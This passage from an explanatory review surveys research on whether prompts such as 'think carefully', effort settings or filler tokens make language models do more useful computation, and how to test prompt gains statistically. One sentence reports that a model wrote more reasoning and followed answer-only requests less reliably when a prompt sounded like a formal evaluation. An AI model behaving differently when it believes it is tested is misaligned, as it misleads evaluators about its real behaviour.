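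*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so the evidence for these results doesn't come only from Claude models.

### Changing content and changing amount

An instruction to think hard may become part of the content that a model represents. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) compared prompts for deep and quick thinking in two reasoning models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The internal states for the two kinds of prompt were clearly different by layer 8 in one model and layer 11 in the other. The logit lens, applied to these differences, gave words such as "detailed" and "extensive" for deep thinking, and "concise" and "shorter" for quick thinking.

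These models seem to represent the instruction largely as a request for longer or shorter text, which they can act on when they are free to write out their reasoning but not when they have to answer immediately. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked highly in the lens while the model counted. This shows that the topic of introspection was active in the model, but not that the model was introspecting.

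No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare "think carefully" with a neutral instruction of similar length while requiring an immediate answer, so we lack even a clear null result. The experiments on thinking about a word used a different task, and Hu and Franke measured preferences on problems with a known tempting answer.

A useful test would include problems on which distrusting the obvious answer doesn't help. For the lily problem, the tester could add a version in which the lake starts empty and gains the same number of lilies every day. The lilies would then cover half the lake after 5 days, so the intuitive answer is correct. If "think carefully" only makes the model avoid obvious answers, accuracy should rise on the original problem and fall on the new version. Newly generated arithmetic problems such as (38 + 47) × 6 would be better still, because they have no single tempting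 wrong answer and the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

Higher accuracy on such sums would suggest that the model was computing better, and researchers could then look for what changed. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens shows the intermediate values 21 and 42 in Claude Opus 4.5. They rise in the ranking together at first, but 21 ranks first about 70% of the way through the layers, 42 does so about 8% of the network's depth later, and the answer, 49, ranks first only in the final layers. If "think carefully" made such intermediate values appear in sums where they had been missing, and the model solved more of those sums, that would be good evidence of additional useful computation.

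The researchers would also need to check that the model uses these values. Gurnee and colleagues did this for questions that require an unstated fact. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Researchers could make the same kind of swap under "think carefully" and under a neutral instruction. If the answer followed the swapped value more often under "think carefully", the model would be relying more on the intermediate step.

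Measuring how late the answer settles, which is the basis of Chen and colleagues' deep-thinking ratio (DTR), would be less informative. A model that switches between 5 and 9 for longer isn't necessarily doing more useful work. In Hu, Lepori and Franke's experiments, the largest models settled on the correct answer earliest.

The copying task could provide another test. A model would read a problem, copy an unrelated sentence, and then answer immediately. One prompt would tell it to work on the problem while copying, and the other would tell it to ignore the problem until the end. The copied text would be the same in both conditions, so the model would have the same number of positions available. Higher accuracy with the first prompt would suggest that the instruction had made the model work on the problem at positions where it otherwise would not have. Lens readings and swaps at those positions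 could confirm this.

All these tests require the model to write no reasoning, so testers have to check its output. An instruction to think carefully can lead a model to write something before answering, and even the instruction to think about a word often changed Gemma's output. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines whether switching off a model's thinking mode removes visible text before the answer. It measures how often the thinking section is empty, how relevant any text before the answer is to the question, and how often that text contains explicit inference. If "think carefully" raised accuracy but also produced more such text, the gain could come from ordinary written reasoning.

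## How much reasoning each written token carries

A model can write out the same working for (38 + 47) × 6 in 60 tokens or in 15, if each word, number, punctuation mark and mathematical symbol counts as one token. The 60-token version is: "To solve this, we first need to work out the sum inside the brackets. Adding 38 and 47 gives us 85. Now we can take that result and multiply it by the 6 outside. Multiplying 85 by 6 gives us 510. Therefore, the final answer to the original problem is equal to 510." The 15-token version is "38 + 47 = 85. 85 × 6 = 510. Answer: 510".

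Suppose the model gets 90% of such problems right in either style. It then produces 15 correct answers per 1,000 tokens in the long style and 60 in the short one. Each forward pass takes about the same amount of computation in both styles, so this ratio doesn't mean that the model computes four times as much per token. The short style uses 15 forward passes per answer instead of 60, which for a model with 8 billion parameters is about 240 billion operations instead of 960 billion. The short style has a higher *reasoning density*, meaning more reasoning in each written token, because it fits the same two calculations into a quarter of the text.

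The 45 extra tokens may still help, because each one takes a forward pass and the model could use those positions as it uses filler. For example, while it writes "Now we can take that result and multiply it by", it can start computing 85 × 6. This hardly matters for an easy problem, but on a harder one a terse style could lower accuracy even if it left out no step.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on small problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, with three lengths of working. Sample answers in the prompt showed the model which format to use. In the longest format, it wrote six equations, copying out the originals and substituting values, and got every problem right. When it wrote only the results, "B = 5, A = 6", it got 99.5% right. When it wrote only "A = 6", it got 77.8%. Leaving out four of the six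 equations therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, but leaving out the intermediate result as well lowered it by another 21.7.

### Asking for shorter or longer reasoning

A prompt affects the length of the reasoning only indirectly. The text grows whenever the model chooses a word like "Wait", which starts another round of checking, over one that leads to a conclusion. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* also follows this choice through the layers of its two reasoning models. The models solved 200 GSM8K problems, and the researchers applied the logit lens just before every "Wait", which gave 535 cases for the larger model and 1,553 for the smaller.

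The larger model has 28 layers. Adding "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt shifted its internal state in layers 8 to 15. In layers 16 to 21, words that signal a change of direction, such as "but" and "however", competed with words that lead to a conclusion, such as "so" and "therefore". "Wait" itself rose sharply only from about layer 22. The smaller model went through the same stages in layers 11 to 22, 23 to 27 and 28 to 35 of its 36. The researchers measured the competition at layer ℓ by dividing the average probability of the turning words T by that of the concluding words S:

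$$\text{DTT}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\overline{P_\ell(T)}}{\overline{P_\ell(S)}}$$

The instruction "Be detailed" raised this ratio and made words like "Wait" more likely, and "Be concise" did the opposite. The researchers got the same effects without changing the prompt by adding or subtracting a "detailed" direction in the model's internal state in the first group of layers. Adding more of this direction made the model's responses longer. In the larger model, the pattern also held for 371 cases of "Hmm" and for 731 cases of "Wait" on medical questions.

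The causal part of this account is convincing because intervening at the start of the chain changed the later stages. The boundaries between the stages are less certain because they depend on what the logit lens can decode. The turning words stay prominent in the last layers partly because the list of them includes "Wait" itself.

A modest change in the odds of a word that starts another check can change the length a lot. Suppose the model starts another check with probability p after each attempt, so the expected number of further checks is p/(1 − p). In an invented example, a prompt raises p from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the expected number of checks from one to three. If each check takes 200 tokens, the prompt adds 400 tokens on average. The model does more computation only because it makes more passes.

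Models are much worse at keeping to a stated number of tokens. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Qwen3-14B to be concise and stated a token limit, which they varied from 512 to 16,384. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The prompt shortened the reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the stated limit made almost no difference. When the limit rose 32-fold, the median length on the science questions rose from 3,741 tokens to 3,925. Only 1.9% of runs on those questions stayed within the 512-token limit.

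However, a classifier could identify the announced limit from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with over 90% accuracy. Once the model began to reason, the classifier mostly did no better than chance.

To test whether the shorter text was also denser, Carlon and colleagues stopped pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens, closed the reasoning section, and took the option the model gave the highest probability. If a run had already finished, they kept its own answer. If the prompt had made the text denser, accuracy should have been higher at equal length.

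The prompt saved tokens mainly by making the model stop sooner, rather than by fitting more reasoning into each token. On the science questions, it changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 points, depending on where the runs were stopped. On MMLU-Pro, it added 2.0 points at 512 tokens and made no clear difference at the three longer limits.

A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, did better. Carlon and colleagues ran it eight times on each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Median length fell from 1,083 tokens to 679, and accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Much of this gain came from runs finishing early, since the share that had already ended with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But the instruction still raised accuracy by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.0) in the 2,476 of 4,000 pairs where neither run had finished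 by 512 tokens.

These unfinished pairs are the experiment's best evidence that a prompt can make written reasoning denser. The effect is small. At 2,048 tokens it was 0.5 points, with an interval of about five points either way. The instruction also asked for an early answer, so the model may have given a provisional answer sooner without reasoning faster.

### Effort settings

Effort settings have a similar effect to requests for brevity. Carlon and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then cut the high-effort reasoning on the same question to the same length. The lower setting was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the cut high-effort reasoning in all eight comparisons of model, benchmark and setting.

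This comparison favours the lower setting because the stopping point is where the lower-effort run ended. A model that has finished is usually ready to answer, while one that would have written another 2,000 tokens may be halfway through an idea. When the researchers stopped all runs at 512 tokens instead, the lower settings led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Most of that lead came from pairs in which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. In pairs where both were unfinished, the difference was small, went in either direction, and was never statistically significant.

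Lower-effort text looks denser, but the unfinished runs show no reliable advantage from this. The text contained more digits and operators and fewer phrases that introduce another strategy, and a classifier could tell the effort setting from the first 64 tokens with 70% accuracy. A reader who judged density by the amount of arithmetic would therefore overestimate how much further the lower-effort model had got.

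Stopping early also made the model overconfident when it was wrong. It gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, depending on the comparison, versus 0.2% to 12% of high-effort runs cut to the same length. High-effort runs could also be more accurate when the researchers let them finish.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found a much weaker effect of the same settings in the same two models. They tested whether effort changes how closely a model's token counts follow the time people need for the same problems. The six tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relational questions such as who is taller than whom, and everyday judgements about causes. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low. The differences were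 larger on tasks that needed longer reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks.

Hu and Wang infer that the effort setting acts as an upper limit on how much the model writes and doesn't control the amount it writes on each problem as it works. The model seems to have learned in training how much to write for a given problem. In 47 of 48 comparisons across the two models, two arithmetic formats and three effort settings, the models wrote more for harder sums, such as those with three numbers instead of two.

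The upper budget is an interpretation, and some of the paper's results don't directly support it. If low effort had cut the longest answers to roughly the same length, token counts should have followed human response times less closely at low effort than at high. But the average correlation was nearly identical at all three settings. A formal test of whether effort changed the correlation was inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, where a value below one third would count as moderate evidence for no change. Most of the problems may have been too short for any budget to matter, in which case the experiment can't show what happens when a budget does matter.

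This would also reconcile the two studies, since a sum leaves little reasoning to cut and a graduate-level science question leaves much more. In 74% of pairs in one of Carlon and colleagues' comparisons, the lower-effort run had finished within 512 tokens while the high-effort run was still going. Effort settings can change length a great deal on some tasks, so a null result on arithmetic doesn't generalise to them.

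### When the written text does the work

A model that writes out its working might have found the answer before it started writing. The text would be an explanation added afterwards, and we could learn nothing from its length about how the model reached the answer. Kudo and colleagues tested this on their small equation problems by training simple classifiers to read the values of A and B from the model's internal state at each position and layer. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no sum appearing in both sets.

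For problems like A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, the best classifier could read the final answer from Qwen2.5-7B in 17.9% of cases before the model started to write. In five of the nine models the figure was exactly 17.8%, which suggests the classifier was guessing the most common digit. The figure rose to nearly 100% while the model wrote its working. The value of B became readable shortly before the model wrote it, and the value of A several equations later.

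The researchers then replaced parts of the internal state with the state from a different problem. If they did this in the relevant part of the written working, the model often gave the other problem's answer. If they did it in the original problem, the final answer rarely changed. They even saw this for the first step: the "5" in "B = 5" depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. In this format, then, the written text really does carry the computation. (Some other model families relied a little more on the question for that step.)

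But the same model got 77.8% of these problems right without writing any working. For most of them, then, it used the text because it was available, and could have answered without it. Evidence that a model relies on its written reasoning therefore doesn't show that it needs to.

The three answer formats also seem to change what the model works out while it is still reading the problem. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the two-step problems:

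| Format of the sample answers | Accuracy | B readable before the reply | A readable before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Results only | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| Final answer only | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

When the sample answers left little or no room for working, classifiers could read both values more easily before the model wrote anything. This suggests that the model did more of the calculation in advance, even though each pass used no more arithmetic. However, the researchers trained separate classifiers for each format, and the model doesn't necessarily use a value that a classifier can read. Swapping in the state from another problem, as they did for the full working, would show whether the model relies more on these early values when it must answer at once.

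The equations contain only single digits and follow a fixed pattern, so Kudo and colleagues caution that ordinary language problems may differ. In a rougher check on harder questions, Carlon and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of the same length from another question, and accuracy fell by about 18 points in both Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Shuffled or random tokens reduced accuracy less. The gain from written reasoning therefore depends on its content as well as on the number of passes, and coherent reasoning about the wrong question may mislead the model.

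*Reasoning that looks right on the page*

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal signal that separates real reasoning from text that only imitates it. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, they found the features whose activity at the first generated token differed most between a direct-answer prompt and a step-by-step prompt. They then artificially increased each feature's activity and kept the features that improved accuracy.

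In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts such as "Think" and "Solve carefully" activated the chosen feature about as strongly as a request for step-by-step reasoning, or more strongly. An imitation prompt told the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but to do no calculations. It activated the feature less than a request for a direct answer did, so the feature doesn't merely track the vocabulary of step-by-step text.

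Raising the feature once, at the first token, increased Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, even though the prompt still asked for a direct answer. This doesn't show that the model reasoned silently, because it had also started to write out its working, and the average reply grew from 17 tokens to 83. The feature was most active at the start of the reply and faded quickly, which also fits a signal that working is about to follow. The imitation prompt forbade calculations, so such a signal should be weak there too.

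A comparison method in the same study comes closer to showing a silent effect. He and colleagues added the average difference between the internal states for the two prompts, instead of raising one feature. On a set of logic puzzles, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.8% to 56.0% while its replies stayed at three tokens. But it raised accuracy by only 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and not at all in Gemma-3-4B, so the Llama result could easily be chance. A stronger test would raise the feature and then force an immediate answer.

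He et al. also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its average reply grew from 421 to 479 tokens. They take this as evidence that long text isn't enough for reliable reasoning.

The GSM8K figures may exaggerate how much suppression lowers accuracy. On GPQA, the unsuppressed model's replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, and its accuracy was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A cap of about 512 tokens seems to have cut off most replies before they reached an answer. If the same cap applied on GSM8K, the longer suppressed replies would have hit it more often, and some of the lost accuracy would be due to missing answers. The logic puzzles are better evidence because their reply lengths vary too much for a 512-token cap. Suppression lowered accuracy on them from 98.8%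 to 62.8% while shortening replies only slightly, from 458 tokens to 401. Even so, interfering with 25 features at every step could damage a model in ways that have little to do with reasoning.

A recent commercial model shows a similar gap between length and accuracy without any tampering. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move between places according to fixed rules. Models must work out, for example, how many different arrangements of counters are possible within a certain number of moves, or whether the system can get stuck. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, and software can check the answers exactly. Guessing scores about 25%, because half of the question categories are yes-or-no.

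On a quarter of the benchmark, which is 1,200 questions, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same prompts with and without a request to reason step by step:

| Internal reasoning | With the request | Without the request |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Off | 25.7% | 24.2% |

Neither difference between the two prompts is statistically significant. At medium effort, the request was redundant because the model would have reasoned anyway. With internal reasoning off, the request left accuracy close to guessing, even though some of the derivations the model wrote were at least as long as its internal reasoning at medium effort. When the researchers read the derivations, they often found counts and conclusions that the model had stated without working them out.

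"Internal reasoning" here also consists of generated tokens, which Koussios and colleagues count, so a derivation of a given length takes about the same number of passes there as in the visible reply. The two kinds of text evidently differed in how much useful work they contained. Perhaps training taught the model to track states and check alternatives in its reasoning section, and to write explanations in its visible reply. Outsiders can't verify this, or rule out that switching off the reasoning changes something else in the model.

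The result also comes from problems on which the model did no better than guessing without internal reasoning, so a small benefit from visible text would be hard to detect. Visible working clearly helps on easier problems such as GSM8K and MATH, where Kurtulush measured gains of over 50 points. PetriBench shows that a long derivation can fail to help, so length is an unreliable sign of reasoning.

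### What token counts, accuracy per token and effort levels measure

The number of tokens a model writes is a good guide to the compute it executes, provided that the model is a standard one without adaptive loops or a variable number of experts. Adding up the cost of each token gives, for T written tokens after a prompt of P tokens,

$$\text{operations} \approx 2NT + 4Ld\left(PT + \frac{T^2}{2}\right)$$

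For the model with 8 billion parameters and a 500-token prompt, writing 1,000 tokens takes about 16.5 trillion operations and writing 10,000 takes about 189 trillion, not counting the work of processing the prompt. Ten times the text takes about 11 times as many operations. Token counts are less useful for comparing models, because each token takes more computation in a larger model and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

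The count doesn't show how much of this arithmetic contributed to the answer. In PetriBench, models that wrote more reasoning tended to score higher. But when Koussios and colleagues controlled for differences between models and between questions, the link between length and correctness mostly disappeared. The exception was a task of finding the fewest moves needed to reach a target, where longer reasoning was still more often right. That task requires following a path in depth, so the extra text may have contained steps that the model couldn't skip.

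Accuracy per token is even easier to misread. These are He and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, with the ratio added:

| Condition | Accuracy | Average tokens | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.5% | 17 | 14.4 |
| Direct answer, feature raised | 73.3% | 83 | 8.8 |
| Step by step | 79.3% | 234 | 3.4 |

The ratio of accuracy to tokens is highest in the condition where the model does worst. When replies are very short, a few correct answers are enough to produce a high ratio, so immediate answers would rank well even on problems the model mostly fails. The gain per additional token is more informative. Accuracy rose by 0.74 points per additional token between 17 and 83 tokens, and by 0.04 between 83 and 234. For a user who pays by the token, the 83-token condition may well be the best choice.

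The accuracy gained per additional token doesn't measure computation per forward pass. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% when Carlon and colleagues stopped it at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. The first 512 tokens added 9.6 points, while the last 6,144 added only 5.8. The later passes involved no less arithmetic, but they added less accuracy, partly because the model had already finished many of the questions and the remaining ones were probably harder.

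An effort level is a label for a trained tendency, and Koussios and colleagues found that levels with the same name often led to very different amounts of reasoning in different models. Within one model, a higher setting usually improves accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.3% of the hardest PetriBench problems at medium effort, 59.8% at high and 77.8% at the highest setting. In a sample of 2,960 wrong answers from many models, classified by GPT-5.6 Sol itself, higher effort was associated with fewer failures to search widely enough or draw valid conclusions, but about the same number of basic errors in applying the rules of the net.

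That pattern fits a model that uses additional text to explore more possibilities, with each step about as reliable as before. It doesn't show whether individual passes became more productive. Per-token internal measures can't answer that question either if they depend on the mix of words, as the deep-thinking ratio does, because changing the effort level also changes that mix. Comparing unfinished runs of equal length on the same question is a direct test, and in GPT-OSS those runs were about equally accurate at all effort levels.

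## Telling extra computation from other effects of a prompt

Suppose a new prompt raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 34% on 1,000 problems that it must answer immediately. The model may have done more useful computation, or it may instead have read the question better, switched to another way of answering, shifted its preference among the possible answers, followed the answer format more closely, or written out some reasoning after all. Several of these can happen together, but they predict different results in further tests.

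### Six explanations and how to separate them

Leaked reasoning is the easiest to detect, because testers can read the output. They need to check even when the prompt asks for only the answer, because models don't always comply. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, told Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, a small open-weight model, to give only the answer, and it still wrote a median of about 1,445 tokens. A prompt's wording can also cause leaks. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B wrote hundreds to thousands more characters of reasoning when the prompt sounded like a formal evaluation, and followed answer-only requests less reliably. If leaked reasoning explains a gain, the gain should disappear when the tester writes the beginning of the reply and leaves room only for the answer.

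A gain from better format compliance should disappear when the tester rescores the same outputs with a program that finds the answer anywhere in the text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) applied this check to four models before and after reinforcement learning, so it measured the effect of training rather than of a prompt. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with a program that read stated answers the same way for both versions of each model. In one example, a model had correctly answered "B) 5 m/s" in a sentence before reinforcement learning, but a program that looked only for a boxed letter marked it wrong.

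Prompts can cause the same problem. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one model answered multiple-choice questions with free-form explanations. The scoring program took the first option letter in each explanation as the answer, and the model scored 48 points below its peers. Language models used as scorers can also make different errors under different prompts. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) found that an apparent 9.3-point difference between two prompts shrank to 2.3 points when a second model rated the same replies.

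A shift in preference can raise accuracy when one answer is more often right than the others. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, used software to rewrite the prompts given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for puzzles about who is lying. One successful prompt included the false claim that these puzzles always have a definite answer. The model's "unknown" answers were usually wrong, so discouraging them helped. The gain should disappear, or turn into a loss, on a set of puzzles where "unknown" is usually right.

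For yes-or-no questions, signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell two cases apart from its tendency to favour one answer. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it to study refusals, but it works equally well for judging whether a sum is correct. Let H be the share of correct sums that the model accepts and F the share of incorrect sums that it accepts. If z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, then

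$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here d′ measures how well the model distinguishes correct sums from incorrect ones, and c, the *criterion*, measures its bias towards rejecting sums. Suppose half of the sums are correct, and under the old prompt the model accepts 50% of the correct sums and 6.7% of the incorrect ones. Then d′ is 1.5, c is 0.75 and accuracy is 71.7%. Under a new prompt, it accepts 77.3% of the correct sums and 22.7% of the incorrect ones. Accuracy rises to 77.3% because c falls to 0, while d′ stays at 1.5.

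Prompts meant to shift a model's preference mostly move its criterion rather than its sensitivity (d′). *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts came from an AI. These preference prompts moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons that had room to show a change, and reliably moved d′ in three. However, a higher d′ doesn't prove that the model computed more. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that changing the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its tokens, affected both sensitivity and criterion, even though temperature doesn't change the arithmetic within a forward pass.

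A switch to another way of answering is harder to tell from extra computation. Asked for 4,817 × 6,392, a model might estimate or calculate. An estimate would be near 30,800,000, while a calculation with one slip might differ from the correct 30,790,264 in a single digit, so the errors can show which method the model used. But calculating probably also uses more of the network than estimating, so a change of method overlaps with extra computation. Varying the amount of filler can help test whether the model needed extra positions or only a cue. If it needed only a cue, five filler tokens should work about as well as 50. In *Reading Between the Dots*, the gains instead grew with the amount of filler, then levelled off, and shrank when the filler became very long.

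Another result looks more like the effect of a cue than of extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B filler made of 50 tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers, and the model kept most of the benefit of animal names alone on the variable-counting task. With the order reversed, it did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone. So the start of the filler matters more than the rest, as we would expect if the start put the model into a certain mode. But copying the internal state at a single position did not transfer the benefit, so if there is a cue, it is spread over many tokens.

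If a prompt helps the model read the question, the gain should depend on where the important information appears, as Leviathan and colleagues found for repeated prompts. The prompt should also help on items that need no calculation, such as naming the second number in a problem, and the gain shouldn't grow with the number of solution steps.

If padding helps by adding useful computation on the problem, it should help only when it comes after the question, where its tokens can attend to the question. The gain should be larger on problems with several parts that the model can work on in parallel. The model should also form intermediate results more often, and changing those results should change its answer.

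### A test in seven steps

1. The tester runs the same newly generated items under each prompt, with the same model version and settings, and runs the old prompt twice to see how much answers vary by themselves. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why this matters. In one of its tasks, GPT-5-mini's answers differed in 32.9% of cases between two equivalent versions of a question, but they also differed in 24.9% of cases when it got the identical version twice.

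2. The tester paraphrases the new instruction several times and adds neutral instructions of the same length. If only one paraphrase works, the cause is probably a detail of its wording. Each model needs its own test. Zhang and Zhang asked for terse drafts instead of full written steps, and Phi went from 83 to 98 correct answers out of 120 while Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 88 to 56.

3. The tester puts equally long padding before the question in one condition and after it in another, with the same explanation of what it is for. Executed compute is then nearly the same in both. A gain in both conditions points to the wording or the added length, and a gain only with padding after the question suggests that the model works on the question there.

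4. The tester checks that the model wrote only the answer, counting every generated token, including any in a hidden reasoning section. Discarding the replies that contain reasoning is a poor substitute for preventing them, because the remaining questions may be easier.

5. The tester uses tasks whose intermediate values are known, such as (38 + 47) × 6, and varies the number of parallel and dependent steps separately. Extra positions should help most with parallel steps.

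6. The tester looks for these values inside the model, for instance with the logit lens. If 85 appears more often under the new prompt, and on the same items where the model newly gets 510, the model has probably done the addition more reliably. How late the prediction settles is a poorer sign, because a late change may only be a choice between phrasings.

7. The tester intervenes. Replacing the internal representation of 85 with that of 95 should change the answer from 510 to 570 if the model uses the value, while an equally large change in an unrelated direction should not. For padding, a KV-cache transplant does the same job.

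*Reading Between the Dots* describes another method for the sixth step that doesn't require knowing the values in advance. The researchers applied the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the layers, subtracted what was common to all examples, and added up the scores. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it what the first model was thinking about. For two-fact sums that DeepSeek V3 got right, Sonnet's top two guesses were the two intended numbers in 82% of cases.

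But when the researchers swapped those numbers in the list for random ones, Sonnet still named both correctly in 39% of cases, presumably because it could infer the atomic numbers from element names also in the list. An interpreter can thus find values that the readout doesn't contain by using facts about chemistry. The systems of equations avoid this problem because their variables have nonsense names. There, the value the researchers were looking for was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases without any interpreter.

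Outsiders using a closed interface can run the same items, paraphrase the instruction, move the padding and choose tasks with known steps. They can't measure or intervene on the model's internal activity, or stop padding from attending to the question. They can check only the output the provider shows, and some providers don't let users write the start of the reply. The provider may also change how it runs the model without telling them.

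Baherwani and colleagues' largest gain may be partly a selection effect. With a count to 100 as filler, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, while Opus 4.5 rose only from 45.8% to 57.0%. The researchers warn that selection may affect the Opus 4.6 results because users can't start that model's reply for it. The margin of error on the 91.7% is 3.1 points, twice that of Opus 4.5, although margins are normally smaller when accuracy is near 100%. This suggests that the figure comes from roughly a twelfth as many replies as the Opus 4.5 figure. If Opus 4.6 kept to the required format mainly on the easier problems, much of the 30-point gain could be due to selection.

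### Testing whether a gain is real

Before asking why accuracy rose from 30% to 34%, the tester should ask whether it rose at all. The answer depends on how many individual problems changed. Suppose the 1,000 problems divide like this:

| | Right with new prompt | Wrong with new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with old prompt | 250 | 50 |
| Wrong with old prompt | 90 | 610 |

The 860 problems with the same result under both prompts say nothing about which prompt is better. If neither is, each of the other 140 is equally likely to have changed in either direction, so we would expect about 70 each way. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual numbers are from an even split. With b problems turning from wrong to right and k turning from right to wrong,

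$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-k)^2}{b+k} = \frac{(90-50)^2}{140} \approx 11.4$$

For one degree of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.0007, so a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests if the prompts were equally good. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That version gives 10.9 and a p-value of about 0.001. An exact calculation is better when few problems change, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to one when fewer than 25 do.

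A tester who treats the two scores as coming from separate samples gets a much weaker result. The pooled accuracy is 32%, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.32 \times 0.68 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{1000} + \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)} \approx 0.0209$$

The gain of 0.04 is 1.92 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This calculation ignores that hard problems tend to be hard under both prompts. If the answers under the two prompts were unrelated, we would expect about 238 problems to improve and 198 to get worse. McNemar's test would then give a statistic of 3.7 and the same p-value of 0.055. The paired test gives a smaller p-value here because only 140 problems changed instead of 436.

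The paired data also give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 6.3 points for the gain. Random variation between runs changes answers in both directions, so it doesn't favour either prompt, but it makes a real gain harder to detect. Running the same problems again doesn't add independent problems. Zhang and Zhang used the same 60 questions in three experiments and point out that these don't count as 180 independent questions.

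A model can get the same number of questions right with two prompts but differ in which ones it gets right. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 7B got 88 of 120 questions right with each prompt, but ten questions went from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong. McNemar's test statistic is zero when these two counts are equal, so the test can't establish that a prompt has no effect on how the model answers.

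A tester who tries many prompts needs a stricter threshold. With 20 useless prompts and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The p-value of 0.0007 is below the corrected threshold for 20 prompts (0.0025) but above the one for 100 prompts (0.0005).

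*Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Zhang and Zhang applied it to 15 pairs of prompts on 500 maths problems. One prompt beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 4.0 points in Gemma 3 4B, but the corrected p-value was 0.106. For hundreds of comparisons, researchers often limit the expected share of findings that are false instead. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method to do this for 408 McNemar tests.

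None of these corrections fixes the estimated size of the best prompt's gain, which tends to be too large because luck helped that prompt come first. In the example above, the standard error of a paired gain is about 1.2 points, so the best of 20 useless prompts would appear to gain about 2.2 points on average if their errors were independent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this inflation by retesting chosen prompts on problems that weren't used to choose them, and a tester can do the same. The bias can arise without any intent to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most published scores of embedding models, which turn text into vectors, were above the median score over many plausible prompts.

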